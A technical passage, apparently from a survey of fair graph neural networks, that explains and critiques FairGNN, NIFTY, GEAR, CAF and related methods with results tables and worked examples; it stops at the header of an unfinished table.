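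Conditional independence fails here because, within group 0, all members with ŝ = 1 have h = 0, while half of those with ŝ = 0 have h = 1. The estimator has in effect learned one of two proxies, and training has removed only the information related to that one. This could plausibly happen in practice, because an estimator with 200 examples may miss a proxy that the classifier learns from its 500 labels. The example shows only that the lack of shared parameters does not rule out such gaps, not that FairGNN leaves them on Pokec.

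The journal version repeats the defence and adds a case where the premise is sounder. In NT-FairGNN, a variant for privacy, each user's device flips the reported attribute with a known probability ρ before sending it. These flips are random and don't depend on the user's features or friends, so conditional independence is a reasonable assumption for these users. It remains doubtful for everyone else, because a GNN still predicts their group.

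NT-FairGNN also corrects the estimator's loss for the flips. If the estimator gives a user a 90% chance of belonging to group 1 and ρ is 20%, the chance that the user's device reports group 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the loss compares this probability with the group the device reported. Dai and Wang tested flip rates of up to 40%, with 1,000 reported regions on each Pokec graph and 100 nationalities on NBA, and ΔSP and ΔEO stayed below 2 points.

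### Results on Pokec and NBA

Dai and Wang tested FairGNN with two backbones, the GCN and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | GCN | 70.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-z | FairGNN with GCN | 70.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Pokec-z | GAT | 70.4 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
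| Pokec-z | FairGNN with GAT | 70.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Pokec-n | FairGNN with GCN | 70.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| NBA | GCN | 71.2 | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| NBA | FairGNN with GCN | 71.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| NBA | GAT | 71.9 | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| NBA | FairGNN with GAT | 71.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On Pokec-z, FairGNN removed about nine tenths of the GCN's ΔSP and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Its ΔSP was also smaller than the MLP's 3.8 points. These values are calculated from the test users' true regions, so any dependence between ŝ and h did not prevent a small gap in decisions.

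None of the five methods that Dai and Wang used for comparison came close to this combination. The lowest ΔSP among them on Pokec-z was 1.9, from a method that trains an adversary on the predicted probabilities of a classifier that doesn't use the graph. That method's accuracy was 65.2%. Adding embeddings from random walks over the graph raised the accuracy to 67.5% but raised ΔSP to 4.7. Bose and Hamilton's method reached 65.9% with a ΔSP of 3.1. The comparison somewhat favours FairGNN, because most of these methods were designed for data in which everyone's group is known.

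The NBA gaps of 1.0 and 0.7 points are so small that they are probably partly due to luck or to how the final model was chosen. A test set of about 200 players has roughly 147 in the larger group and 53 in the smaller. On such a sample, a classifier that gave half the players a positive prediction regardless of nationality would typically show a ΔSP of about 6 points by chance. FairGNN's covariance penalty should lower this figure because it covers all 403 players, including those in the test set. But even if the gap over all 403 were exactly zero, a random half of them would typically show a gap of 4 or 5 points.

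### What each part contributes

Dai and Wang removed the parts one at a time on Pokec-z. Without the estimator, the adversary and the covariance term could use only the 200 known regions, and ΔSP was much larger than with the full method. Removing either the adversary or the covariance term also made ΔSP much larger, though it was still far below that of an ordinary GNN. Each penalty therefore reduces ΔSP beyond what the other achieves alone.

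However, a low ΔSP is only weak evidence about the representation, and in FairGNN the covariance term also acts directly on the predictions. Measuring how much group information the adversary removed from h would require training a new model to predict the group from h.

To test how accurate the estimator must be, Dai and Wang replaced the GCN estimator with an MLP, which predicts region less well (an AUC of 0.69 against 0.80). ΔSP was only slightly worse. They also varied the number of nodes whose region was known from 200 to 3,000. FairGNN's ΔSP was low throughout, but the version without an estimator was effective only when many nodes' regions were known.

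Both findings are consistent with the theorem, which requires only an informative estimate, but neither tests conditional independence. An MLP and a GCN differ in how often they are wrong, while the counterexample depends on whether their errors are related to the classifier's representation. In both experiments, Dai and Wang also chose the users with known regions at random, so any estimator had a representative sample to learn from.

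### Instability and the weight of the adversary

Adversarial training is known to be unstable, and Dai and Wang added the covariance term partly for this reason. Unlike in ordinary training, where the objective is fixed, the GNN and the adversary each change the other's objective as they learn. A simple game shows the difficulty. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize the product xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If they start at x = 1, y = 0 and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, they move to (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.2). They continue to circle the solution, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% at every step.

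On Pokec-z with the GAT backbone, ΔSP first fell and then rose as the weight of FairGNN's adversarial term increased. Dai and Wang attribute the rise to the difficulty of reaching the optimum when that term dominates. ΔSP fell consistently as the covariance weight increased. Accuracy dropped quickly when either weight was too large.

The best results came with an adversary weight between 0.001 and 0.01 and a covariance weight between 5 and 20. In discussing these ranges, the paper uses α for the adversary's weight and β for the covariance weight, the reverse of its notation in the objective. It lists the GAT settings as α = 2 and β = 0.1 in one experiment and as α = 0.1 and β = 2 in another.

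A poor estimator can also stall adversarial training. Lina and Silva (2023), in *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes*, point out that if the estimated groups are inaccurate, h may have nearly the same distribution in both groups from the start. By the earlier equation, when q₁ − q₀ is close to zero, so is the difference between the estimated groups, however much h reveals about the real ones. The adversary then fails even without debiasing, and its loss gives the classifier almost no training signal.

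Lina and Silva tested this on artificial graphs with different degrees of homophily. When homophily was low, which makes both groups and labels hard to predict, FairGNN and the other methods they compared failed to learn the labels. When homophily was higher, these methods learned the labels but were more biased than Lina and Silva's own method.

### When disclosure is not random

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, argue that members of advantaged groups may disclose their group more readily, while others hold back for fear of discrimination, and that FairGNN does not account for this difference. They did not test this argument in their experiments, because they hid 40% of the group labels at random. Even with labels hidden at random, FairGNN did not narrow the age gap on Credit defaulter, where its ΔSP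 was 12.3 points compared with 11.7 for a GCN.

Lina and Silva illustrate the problem with a model that decides who receives credit when some applicants' genders are missing. Among applicants with a known gender, ΔSP is 0.25. If each missing gender is filled in with the majority gender among the applicant's neighbours, ΔSP falls to 0.09, but a different assignment of the same missing values gives 0.47. A method that trains on the majority-based values would have little measured bias to remove.

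They then hid the attribute of the people with the fewest links, whose group is hardest for a GNN to estimate. When fewer than half of the attributes were visible, a separately trained GCN estimator, like the one in FairGNN, consistently underestimated the correlation between group and label. The largest error was on NBA, where the estimated and true correlations differed by up to 433% when 20% of nationalities were visible. Hiding attributes at random caused a smaller error.

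Their method, Better Fair than Sorry (BFtS), turns the estimator into a second adversary. The estimator still has to match the known attributes, but it tries to assign everyone else to the groups that make the classifier appear most biased. Lina and Silva prove that the resulting classifier minimizes the largest gap that any such assignment can produce. This protects against an estimator whose guesses hide bias, but it sometimes penalizes the classifier for gaps between groups that do not exist.

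### Learning with no demographic data

FairGNN cannot run when no one's group is known, because its estimator needs at least some known attributes. *fairGNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US credit rules, which require lenders to treat applicants fairly without asking for their race, religion or sex.

fairGNN-WOD replaces that estimator with a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data into a few hidden variables and learns by reconstructing the data from them. From the features X and links A, an encoder computes a hidden vector Z, and from Z it infers a binary variable S. The model must then reconstruct the links from S, and the features from S and the links. Wang, Liu and colleagues treat S as the missing sensitive attribute.

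The training objective also penalizes dependence between Z and the label, so that the model does not, for example, infer applicants' race from the bank's loan decisions. The penalty is the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, the highest correlation between any transformation of Z and any transformation of the label. It is zero only if Z and the label are independent.

The second stage freezes the autoencoder, so training cannot improve fairness by reassigning people to groups. A GNN then splits each representation into several channels, and a discriminator identifies those that predict S. A learned mask, helped by a covariance penalty like FairGNN's, hides the group information in these channels. This is meant to leave the other channels unchanged and keep useful information that merely correlates with the group, such as an applicant's school.

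Wang, Liu and colleagues hid every sensitive attribute in the training and validation data and compared the result with a GCN. F1 combines precision and recall, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, fairGNN-WOD | F1, GCN | F1, fairGNN-WOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit defaulter | 11.7 | 3.6 | 86.8 | 86.1 |
| Pokec-z | 7.5 | 2.8 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| Pokec-n | 8.4 | 2.8 | 63.1 | 62.6 |

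FairGNN was not part of the comparison, so these results do not show how much a few hundred known attributes would have added.

The main doubt is whether S is the attribute anyone cares about. The objective does not include region or age, so S can be any two-way split that helps explain the links and features. In Pokec-z, strong homophily makes region a likely candidate. In Credit defaulter, links join people with similar payment records, and a split into heavy and light spenders might explain the links better than age does. Wang, Liu and colleagues criticize an earlier method because its groups may not match the real demographics, and the same objection applies to their own method. The drop in ΔSP on Credit defaulter is evidence that S was useful there, but a lender without demographic data could not measure that drop.

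BFtS can also work without known attributes. It infers the group from the label, which fairGNN-WOD tries to avoid. It assumes that the advantaged group receives most of the good outcomes and trains its estimator on the labels as if they were group memberships. With no known regions, its ΔSP on Pokec-z was 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 for the only other method that Lina and Silva could run in this setting. The assumption suits data in which one group clearly does worse, but it is less justified on Pokec, where neither field of work is the better outcome.

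Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, object to predicting the missing attribute because a fairness penalty based on wrong groups may do nothing or increase bias. In their tests, Fairwos, another method that infers the attribute first, did worse than an ordinary GCN on Pokec-z (a ΔSP of 8.7, compared with 8.2) but slightly better on Pokec-n. They did not test fairGNN-WOD.

Zhu and colleagues' alternative gives extra weight to misclassified people, especially those whose loss would change most if their features changed slightly. On artificial graphs, this sensitivity differed more between groups as the data became more biased. With a GCN, the method reduced ΔSP from 11.9 to 4.7 on Credit defaulter, though with a standard deviation of 4.6 across five runs, and from 2.8 to 0.9 on Pokec-n. On Pokec-z, the two regions' distributions overlapped completely, so they first train a deliberately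 biased model to separate them.

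## NIFTY: making the representation ignore a flipped attribute

NIFTY treats group bias as a form of instability. A network is stable if a small change in someone's data, such as a slightly higher income or one missing link, changes their representation only slightly. Flipping the recorded sensitive attribute s is also a small change, so Agarwal and colleagues use the same tools to limit the effect of both kinds of change.

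They define stability as Lipschitz continuity:

‖ENC(ũ) − ENC(u)‖ ≤ L × ‖b̃ − b‖

Here b lists all of person u's features and links, b̃ is the same list after a change, and ũ is the person with the changed data. The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the encoder can magnify a change. If L is 2, a change of 0.1 in one feature moves the representation by at most 0.2. Flipping the sensitive attribute changes one entry of b by 1, so it moves the representation by at most L.

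Flip invariance requires more than stability, because flipping s must not change the representation at all. Stability alone could guarantee this only if L were 0, and the encoder would then give everyone the same representation. Stability still seems to help. RobustGCN, a GCN variant that resists tampering with the data, has no fairness objective. Yet when Agarwal and colleagues flipped s in the Recidivism graph (also called Bail), only 2.6% of its predictions changed, compared with 9.0% for an ordinary GCN.

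### Altered copies of the graph

During training, NIFTY compares the original graph with noisy and flipped copies. A noisy copy gives each feature except the sensitive attribute s a 10% chance of receiving random noise and drops each link with probability 0.001. A flipped copy changes s from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The average defendant in Recidivism has 34 links and so only about a 3% chance of losing any of them in a given copy, which means training teaches the network little about missing links.

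The NIFTY paper defines fairness by flipping s for one person and keeping everything else constant, but the method flips s for everyone at once, according to the survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022). *Fair graph representation learning* (Franco, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024) and *FairGNN-Bagging* (Valdivia, Barros and colleagues), which both extend NIFTY, describe the method the same way.

The difference matters because a GNN also uses the neighbours' values of s. Suppose a network ignores a person's own s but uses the share of their neighbours who belong to group 1. Flipping only that person's s does not change their representation, so the network meets the paper's definition, even though homophily makes the neighbours' groups a good predictor of the person's own. Flipping everyone's s changes the share, which reveals that the representation depends on s.

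Invariance to flipping everyone's sensitive attribute also doesn't guarantee invariance to flipping one person's. If a network checks only whether a person belongs to the same group as most of their neighbours, flipping everyone's attribute leaves the answer unchanged, but flipping that person's alone reverses it.

For a GCN, flipping everyone's s is probably the more useful test. The average client in Credit defaulter has 96 links, so a client's own data gets only about 1% of the weight in the average that a GCN layer computes. Flipping one client's s would barely change that average, even if the network relied heavily on age.

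### The twin-network loss

The encoder processes the original graph and an altered copy with the same weights, an arrangement known as a Siamese or twin network. This gives each person two representations, z and z̃. A small linear layer t, called the predictor, then tries to predict each one from the other. The similarity loss is the average over people of

½ × [D(t(z), sg(z̃)) + D(t(z̃), sg(z))]

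D is the cosine distance, which is 0 if two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the training algorithm treat a vector as a constant. The first term therefore moves t(z) towards z̃ but not z̃ towards t(z). This design comes from self-supervised learning, where the operator helps prevent the encoder from minimizing the loss by giving everything the same representation.

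The full objective combines the similarity loss L_s with the ordinary classification loss L_c:

(1 − λ)L_c + λL_s

Agarwal and colleagues set λ to 0.6, which gives similarity one and a half times the weight of classification. They also tried other values on German credit with the graph isomorphism network (GIN) as the backbone. A λ of 0.1 was enough to reduce the flip rate by 94%. They report that values between 0.1 and 0.5 did not harm predictions, so their default is slightly above that range.

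The similarity loss between the original and flipped graphs can be zero even if the representation is not flip-invariant. Suppose z is (1, 0) for everyone in group 0 and (0, 1) for everyone in group 1, so a flip exchanges the two vectors. If t swaps the coordinates, it predicts z̃ perfectly from z, and the loss is zero even though z encodes only the group. The loss on the noisy copies penalizes this solution because s is not flipped in them, so t must leave z roughly unchanged to match them.

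Cosine distance also ignores length. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine distance of 0, but a classifier that approves people whose coordinates add up to more than 4 would reject the first and approve the second. The flip rate is a better check because it counts changed decisions.

### Normalizing the self-weights

NIFTY also changes the network itself. Agarwal and colleagues write a layer as

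h_u(k) = φ(W_a h_u(k−1) + W_n Σ h_v(k−1))

where the sum runs over u's neighbours and φ is a nonlinear function. The matrix W_a contains the self-weights, which apply to the person's own vector, and W_n contains the weights for the neighbours.

Before each training step, NIFTY divides W_a by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples one coordinate and halves another has a spectral norm of 3. Dividing it by 3 gives a matrix that leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 1/6. The norm is always 1 after the division, so if it was 0.5 before, the effect of every input doubles. NIFTY does not normalize W_n.

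### What the theorems establish

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the encoder is stable, with L equal to the product of the norms of W_a over all layers. The proof compares a layer's output before and after a change in the data. If φ does not increase distances, the difference is at most

‖W_a × (change in u's own vector) + W_n × (change in the sum over neighbours)‖

Agarwal and colleagues then drop the second term, arguing that it is close to 0 because the probability of dropping a link is so small. But losing a link can still have a large effect when it happens. Suppose a network has one layer and one feature, W_a is 1, W_n is 10 and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. A person with a value of 0 and a single neighbour with a value of 1 has the representation 10. Removing the link reduces it to 0, although the theorem allows a change of at most 1.

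The neighbour term can matter even when no links change. In the flipped copy, all the neighbours' values of s change too, and W_n can magnify this change by any amount. In a network with two or more layers, a change in one person's data also spreads to their neighbours and returns to that person in the next layer. The bound does hold if the encoder has one layer and only the person's own features change. The encoders in the experiments had one layer, but the flipped copies changed everyone's s.

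Theorem 2 applies the same bound to a flip. Since a flip changes b by 1, the representation changes by at most the product of the norms, which is 1 after normalization. This bound is too weak to guarantee fairness. An encoder that outputs only s has a self-weight of 1 and reaches the bound. A classifier that approves everyone with z above ½ then has a flip rate of 100% and a ΔSP of 1.

Even a much smaller bound would not be enough without a limit on the classifier's weights, which can turn a tiny change in z into a different decision. A useful guarantee would compare the most a flip could change a person's score with the distance between that score and the cut-off.

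Proposition 1 states that if the representation is flip-invariant, so is any classifier that uses it. This follows directly, because if z stays the same, so does f(z). The paper's proof instead replaces flip invariance with zero mutual information between s and z, then uses the data-processing inequality to conclude that the prediction is independent of s.

That conclusion would guarantee statistical parity, but the example of the lender who approves people by neighbourhood showed that flip invariance does not imply zero mutual information. NIFTY's own results include a similar case. With one backbone on Credit defaulter, flipping s changed only 0.02% of predictions, yet ΔSP was 11.8 points and varied by only 0.1 between runs.

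### Results with five backbones

Agarwal and colleagues added NIFTY to five kinds of GNN: the GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE, jumping knowledge (JK) and Infomax. GraphSAGE has separate weights for a person and their neighbours, JK uses shortcuts between layers to combine information from near and distant neighbours, and Infomax learns representations that are informative about the graph as a whole. The table shows each measure without and with NIFTY, in per cent and averaged over five runs.

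| Dataset | Backbone | Flip rate | ΔSP | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | GCN | 9.02 → 0.84 | 8.49 → 3.16 | 86.52 → 81.40 |
| Recidivism | GIN | 12.40 → 1.09 | 9.91 → 6.57 | 81.32 → 84.28 |
| Recidivism | GraphSAGE | 6.39 → 0.46 | 1.82 → 6.43 | 91.29 → 92.43 |
| Recidivism | Infomax | 6.34 → 0.56 | 7.41 → 4.04 | 89.24 → 79.67 |
| Recidivism | JK | 4.20 → 0.64 | 7.60 → 4.28 | 88.60 → 81.73 |
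| Credit defaulter | GCN | 2.04 → 0.63 | 10.76 → 12.40 | 72.97 → 71.92 |
| Credit defaulter | GIN | 14.89 → 0.59 | 13.48 → 4.93 | 73.71 → 71.28 |
| Credit defaulter | GraphSAGE | 12.04 → 0.35 | 15.66 → 12.65 | 75.19 → 73.27 |
| Credit defaulter | Infomax | 4.87 → 0.09 | 14.57 → 11.83 | 74.17 → 71.86 |
| Credit defaulter | JK | 6.03 → 0.02 | 12.70 → 11.77 | 73.80 → 72.07 |

NIFTY lowered the flip rate in every case, from an average of 7.8% to 0.5% over the ten rows. Average ΔSP fell only from 10.2 to 7.8 points, but on German credit, ΔSP fell by more than 60% with every backbone.

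Agarwal and colleagues report that NIFTY lowers ΔSP by 43.56% on average across the three datasets. Their published results give this figure only if the two increases, for GraphSAGE on Recidivism and the GCN on Credit defaulter, count as no change. With the increases included, the average reduction is 25.7%. They also report an average reduction of 34.70% in ΔEO, which again requires counting increases, this time three, as no change. Including them gives 23.3%. GraphSAGE on Recidivism accounts for most of the difference, because its ΔSP and ΔEO both more than doubled from low starting values.

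NIFTY lowered AUC in 12 of the 15 combinations of backbone and dataset, although the paper also concludes that it does not sacrifice predictive performance. The losses on Credit defaulter were 1 to 2.4 points, but on Recidivism they reached 9.6 points with Infomax.

NIFTY improved stability less than flip invariance. Random noise in the features still changed the predictions for 12% to 26% of the Recidivism test set, depending on the backbone, while flipping race changed about 1% or less. Predictions probably stay the same after a flip mainly because NIFTY trains on flipped copies, rather than because the model resists small changes in general.

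### The effect of each component

To separate the similarity loss from the normalization, Agarwal and colleagues tested each one alone on Recidivism with a GCN.

| Version | Flip rate | ΔSP | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 9.02 | 8.49 | 86.52 | 77.50 |
| Normalization only | 2.61 | 5.86 | 80.02 | 67.51 |
| Similarity loss only | 1.64 | 4.29 | 84.83 | 76.15 |
| Both (NIFTY) | 0.84 | 3.16 | 81.40 | 69.24 |

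The paper cites a 90.7% reduction in the flip rate as evidence for its theory of normalization, but that figure is for the full method. Normalization alone reduced the flip rate by 71%, which is still substantial given how little its theoretical bound guarantees.

Normalization was also the main source of the lost accuracy. On its own, it lowered AUC by 6.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the similarity loss. This may be because normalization limits the effect of every feature, including useful ones. Adding it to the similarity loss reduced ΔSP by another 1.1 points and the flip rate by 0.8, but both differences are smaller than the variation between runs with the similarity loss alone. For a user who cares about accuracy, the similarity loss alone looks like the better choice on this dataset.

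### Why the gap can grow as the flip rate falls

Agarwal and colleagues argue that NIFTY improves group fairness indirectly because it "reduces information on protected attributes". They add that it makes fairness and stability easier to achieve together. The first claim is reasonable for the recorded attribute, but the part of the gap between groups that comes from proxies can remain.

The gap can even grow if the model was using s to offset a proxy. Suppose a bail model that relies mainly on past arrests would release 60% of White defendants and 50% of Black defendants. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the model may learn to correct for this by using race, which raises the second figure to 58% and leaves ΔSP at 2 points. Training the model to ignore race removes the correction, so the flip rate falls to 0 but ΔSP rises to 10 points.

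Something like this may have happened with GraphSAGE on Recidivism, where ΔSP rose from 1.82 to 6.43, far more than the variation between runs. But removing a useful correction should make predictions worse, and AUC rose by 1.1 points. The shares of positive labels may also differ by race, with the new model's predictions following this difference more closely. The paper does not investigate the increase in ΔSP.

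The increase in the GCN's ΔSP on Credit defaulter, from 10.76 to 12.40, may not be real, because the GCN's ΔSP had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across runs. Valdivia and colleagues repeated the comparison with NIFTY's original settings and ten random seeds, and found that ΔSP fell from 5.81 to 1.96. The flip rate in the original experiment was only 2% before NIFTY, so NIFTY probably had little direct use of age to remove, unless the flips were concentrated in the smaller age group.

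The original experiments do not test whether NIFTY achieves a lower ΔSP than a GNN trained without the s column. This comparison is important because the simpler GNN has a flip rate of 0 by construction. Unlike that GNN, NIFTY needs s as an input during both training and prediction, which some laws prohibit, as Franco and colleagues point out.

### Extensions of NIFTY

Several researchers have tried to make NIFTY act on links and proxies too. *Biased Edge Dropout in NIFTY for Fair Graph Representation Learning* (Caldart, Pasa and colleagues, 2022) replaced random link dropping with a version that takes the sensitive attribute into account. Franco and colleagues developed the idea further with an algorithm that drops links at random, then checks what share of the remaining links join people from the same group. If the share is above a chosen limit, the algorithm swaps some of the same-group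 links for dropped links between different groups.

The number of links between groups limits how much dropping links can lower the same-group share. In Dai and Wang's Pokec-z graph, 95% of links join users from the same region, and only about 39,800 do not. If the algorithm drops half of all links but keeps all of those 39,800, the share of same-region links is still 91%. Lowering it to 77% requires dropping 80% of links.

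Franco and colleagues also transform the features before training NIFTY to reduce the influence of proxies. They use an autoencoder whose loss penalizes both reconstruction errors and the distance between the two groups' average compressed features. Matching these averages can weaken a proxy such as income, but it does not make the groups' distributions equal.

In Franco and colleagues' experiments, the two changes reduced ΔSP from 31 to 3 points on Bail, where accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and from 57 to 5 points on Credit defaulter, where accuracy rose slightly. These improvements are probably overstated because the version of NIFTY they compared against performed poorly. On Credit defaulter, flipping s changed 85% of that version's predictions, compared with 0.6% in the original NIFTY paper. Franco and colleagues trained for 100 epochs instead of 1,000 and dropped at least 20% of links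 instead of 0.1%, which may explain the difference.

Valdivia and colleagues compared biased edge dropping with NIFTY, using NIFTY's original settings. They also trained 20 NIFTY models on differently altered graphs and combined their predictions by voting. The results are percentages averaged over ten seeds.

| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | ΔSP | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | GCN | 5.08 | 6.55 | 93.65 |
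| Recidivism | NIFTY | 0.88 | 3.49 | 85.93 |
| Recidivism | NIFTY with biased edge dropping | 0.82 | 3.77 | 85.65 |
| Recidivism | Vote of 20 NIFTY models | 2.14 | 2.93 | 88.91 |
| Credit defaulter | GCN | 5.58 | 5.81 | 69.28 |
| Credit defaulter | NIFTY | 0.75 | 1.96 | 68.56 |
| Credit defaulter | NIFTY with biased edge dropping | 0.76 | 1.79 | 68.61 |
| Credit defaulter | Vote of 20 NIFTY models | 0.06 | 0.89 | 69.14 |

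Biased edge dropping made almost no difference on either dataset, so the large gains Franco and colleagues report may have come from the transformed features or from the weak comparison. Voting was more effective. On Credit defaulter, it halved ΔSP and reduced its standard deviation across seeds from 1.12 to 0.13, which suggests that part of a single model's gap comes from chance variation in training. On Recidivism, voting lowered ΔSP slightly but more than doubled the flip rate, so the two measures again moved in opposite directions. It also recovered some of the lost AUC there, but F1 stayed at about 64, compared with 83 for the GCN.

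Adversarial debiasing can also use the Lipschitz constant. In *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint*, Chen et al. derive an upper bound on the constant for adversarially trained GNNs and keep that bound small during training. They report better fairness and accuracy than other adversarial methods on three datasets.

None of these changes makes the flipped copy more realistic. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) object to simple flipping because, if group membership has influenced a person's income or friendships, changing only the recorded group produces someone who might never exist. *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) instead models how the other features and the links would change along with the group.

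## Counterfactual graphs in which neighbours and edges also change

NIFTY flips only the recorded group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) instead asked in *Counterfactual Fairness* what prediction a person would have received if they had belonged to the other group from the start. GEAR and CAF later applied this idea to graphs. GEAR generates the graph that would have resulted, and CAF looks for a similar real person in the other group.

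### Recomputing what the attribute causes

The definition requires a causal model, a set of equations that give each recorded fact as a function of its causes. Some causes are background variables U, which nobody recorded and which the model does not explain, such as talent. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background variables from their data.
2. Set the sensitive attribute s to the other value.
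3. Recompute everything that s causes, keeping the background variables fixed.

A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute s,

P(ŷ_{s←0}(U) = 1 | x, s) = P(ŷ_{s←1}(U) = 1 | x, s)

where ŷ_{s←1}(U) is the prediction after setting s to 1 and recomputing.

For example, suppose income in thousands is 30 + 10s + U. Ana is in group 0 and earns 38, so her U is 8. In group 1 she would earn 48. Suppose also that two people become friends if their closeness, another background variable, is at least 3 when they are in the same group or at least 5 when they are in different groups.

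| Person | Group | Income | Closeness to Ana | Friend now | Friend if Ana were in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 | 32 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Carl | 0 | 30 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Dina | 1 | 44 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Eva | 1 | 46 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

A lender averages each applicant's income with their friends' incomes and approves anyone above 40. Ana's average is 36.5, and flipping her recorded group does not change it. In the counterfactual graph, her own income rises and Dina replaces Carl among her friends, so the average is 42.5 and the lender approves her. In practice, Ana's income reveals her U exactly, but a friendship reveals only that closeness is above a threshold, so the definition uses probabilities.

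Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that s does not cause. A lender could therefore base decisions on U, computed as income − 30 − 10s. Like the encoder that corrected test scores by group, this rule is not flip-invariant because it uses s. A rule based on income alone is flip-invariant but not counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, including race removes the overcharge.

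They also measured the loss in accuracy by predicting first-year grades from the records of 21,790 US law students. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 for a model that used race and sex, 0.894 for one that omitted them, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models.

### GEAR: generating the changed graph

Ma, Guo and colleagues extended the definition to graphs in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*. It requires a person's representation to have the same distribution whichever groups everyone in the graph belongs to, with features and links recomputed each time. A graph of n people has 2ⁿ such assignments, so GEAR trains on a small sample of them:

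1. For each person, it selects the 20 most important nodes, including the person, by a score based on random walks.
2. A variational autoencoder compresses each node of this subgraph into a vector h, then reconstructs the features and links from h and s. An adversary tries to predict the average s in the subgraph from the vectors, and the encoder learns to prevent this.
3. GEAR keeps h fixed, flips the person's own s and reconstructs the subgraph. It also makes copies in which it assigns the other nodes' groups at random.
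4. A GNN encodes the original and altered subgraphs, and the loss penalizes differences between the person's representations.

Steps 2 and 3 correspond to Kusner and colleagues' procedure, with h in the role of U. The final objective is

L_p + λ × average of [(1 − λ_s) d(z, z_self) + λ_s d(z, z_neigh)] + μ‖θ‖²

L_p is the classification loss, d is a distance such as cosine distance, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The vectors z, z_self and z_neigh come from the original subgraph, the copy with the person's own s flipped, and the copies with altered neighbours, respectively. Ma and colleagues set λ to 0.6 and λ_s to 0.4.

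*Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) describes this same general approach, in which a method approximates the counterfactual graph and pulls the original and counterfactual representations together. GEAR differs from NIFTY mainly in how it makes the counterfactual copy. The copy depends on the adversary in step 2, because if h still contains the group, the autoencoder can ignore the new s and reconstruct nearly the original subgraph.

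To measure counterfactual fairness, Ma and colleagues assigned 0%, 50% or 100% of people to group 1, recomputed the graph and measured the share of predictions that changed, which they call δCF. The table, in per cent, compares GEAR with GraphSAGE, NIFTY using GraphSAGE, and two reduced versions of GEAR.

| Method | δCF, synthetic | δCF, Bail | δCF, Credit | ΔSP, Bail | ΔSP, Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
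| GraphSAGE | 17.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| NIFTY | 14.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| GEAR without altered copies | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| GEAR with simple flips | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| GEAR | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

GEAR had the lowest δCF on all three graphs, and its AUC was 1 to 4 points higher than NIFTY's. But the generated copies account for only a small part of the improvement. On the synthetic graph, δCF was 1.2% even without any altered copies. On Bail and Credit, simply flipping s produced most of the reduction that the altered copies did.

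GEAR's ΔSP was no lower than NIFTY's, which suggests that the causal model may be wrong. If people's background variables U are independent of s, counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity, because both groups have the same distribution of U and changing s does not alter the predictions. A δCF of 0.1% should therefore come with a ΔSP close to zero, but ΔSP on Credit was 10.4 points, far too large to be chance in a test set of 6,000 people.

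The likely reason is how Ma and colleagues computed δCF on real data, where the true counterfactuals are unknown. They fitted a simple causal model that shifts each person's features by the difference between the group averages and then redraws the links. The model treats any other difference between the groups, such as a wider spread of incomes, as background. They report that other causal models gave generally consistent results.

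### CAF: matching real people

In *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) object that GEAR's generator has no real counterfactuals to learn from. Their method, CAF, instead uses other people in the data as counterfactuals. Its causal model divides the hidden causes of a person's features and links into content C, which determines the label, and environment E, which the sensitive attribute determines. A GNN computes a vector for each person, and CAF treats half of it as content c and the other half as environment e.

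CAF first trains an ordinary GNN and uses its predictions as labels for people whose labels are unknown. Every ten epochs, it then finds two sets of ten matches for each person, choosing those with the closest vectors:

- people with the same label and a different group, whose c should be similar
- people with the same group and a different label, whose e should be similar

The objective is L_pred + αL_inv + βL_suf. L_pred is the classification loss on c alone. L_inv penalizes the distances between matched people and any overlap in direction between c and e. L_suf is the error in predicting links from the full vectors, which discourages the network from discarding useful information.

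Guo and colleagues compared CAF with NIFTY using GraphSAGE, averaging over ten runs. The results are percentages.

| Dataset | Method | AUC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
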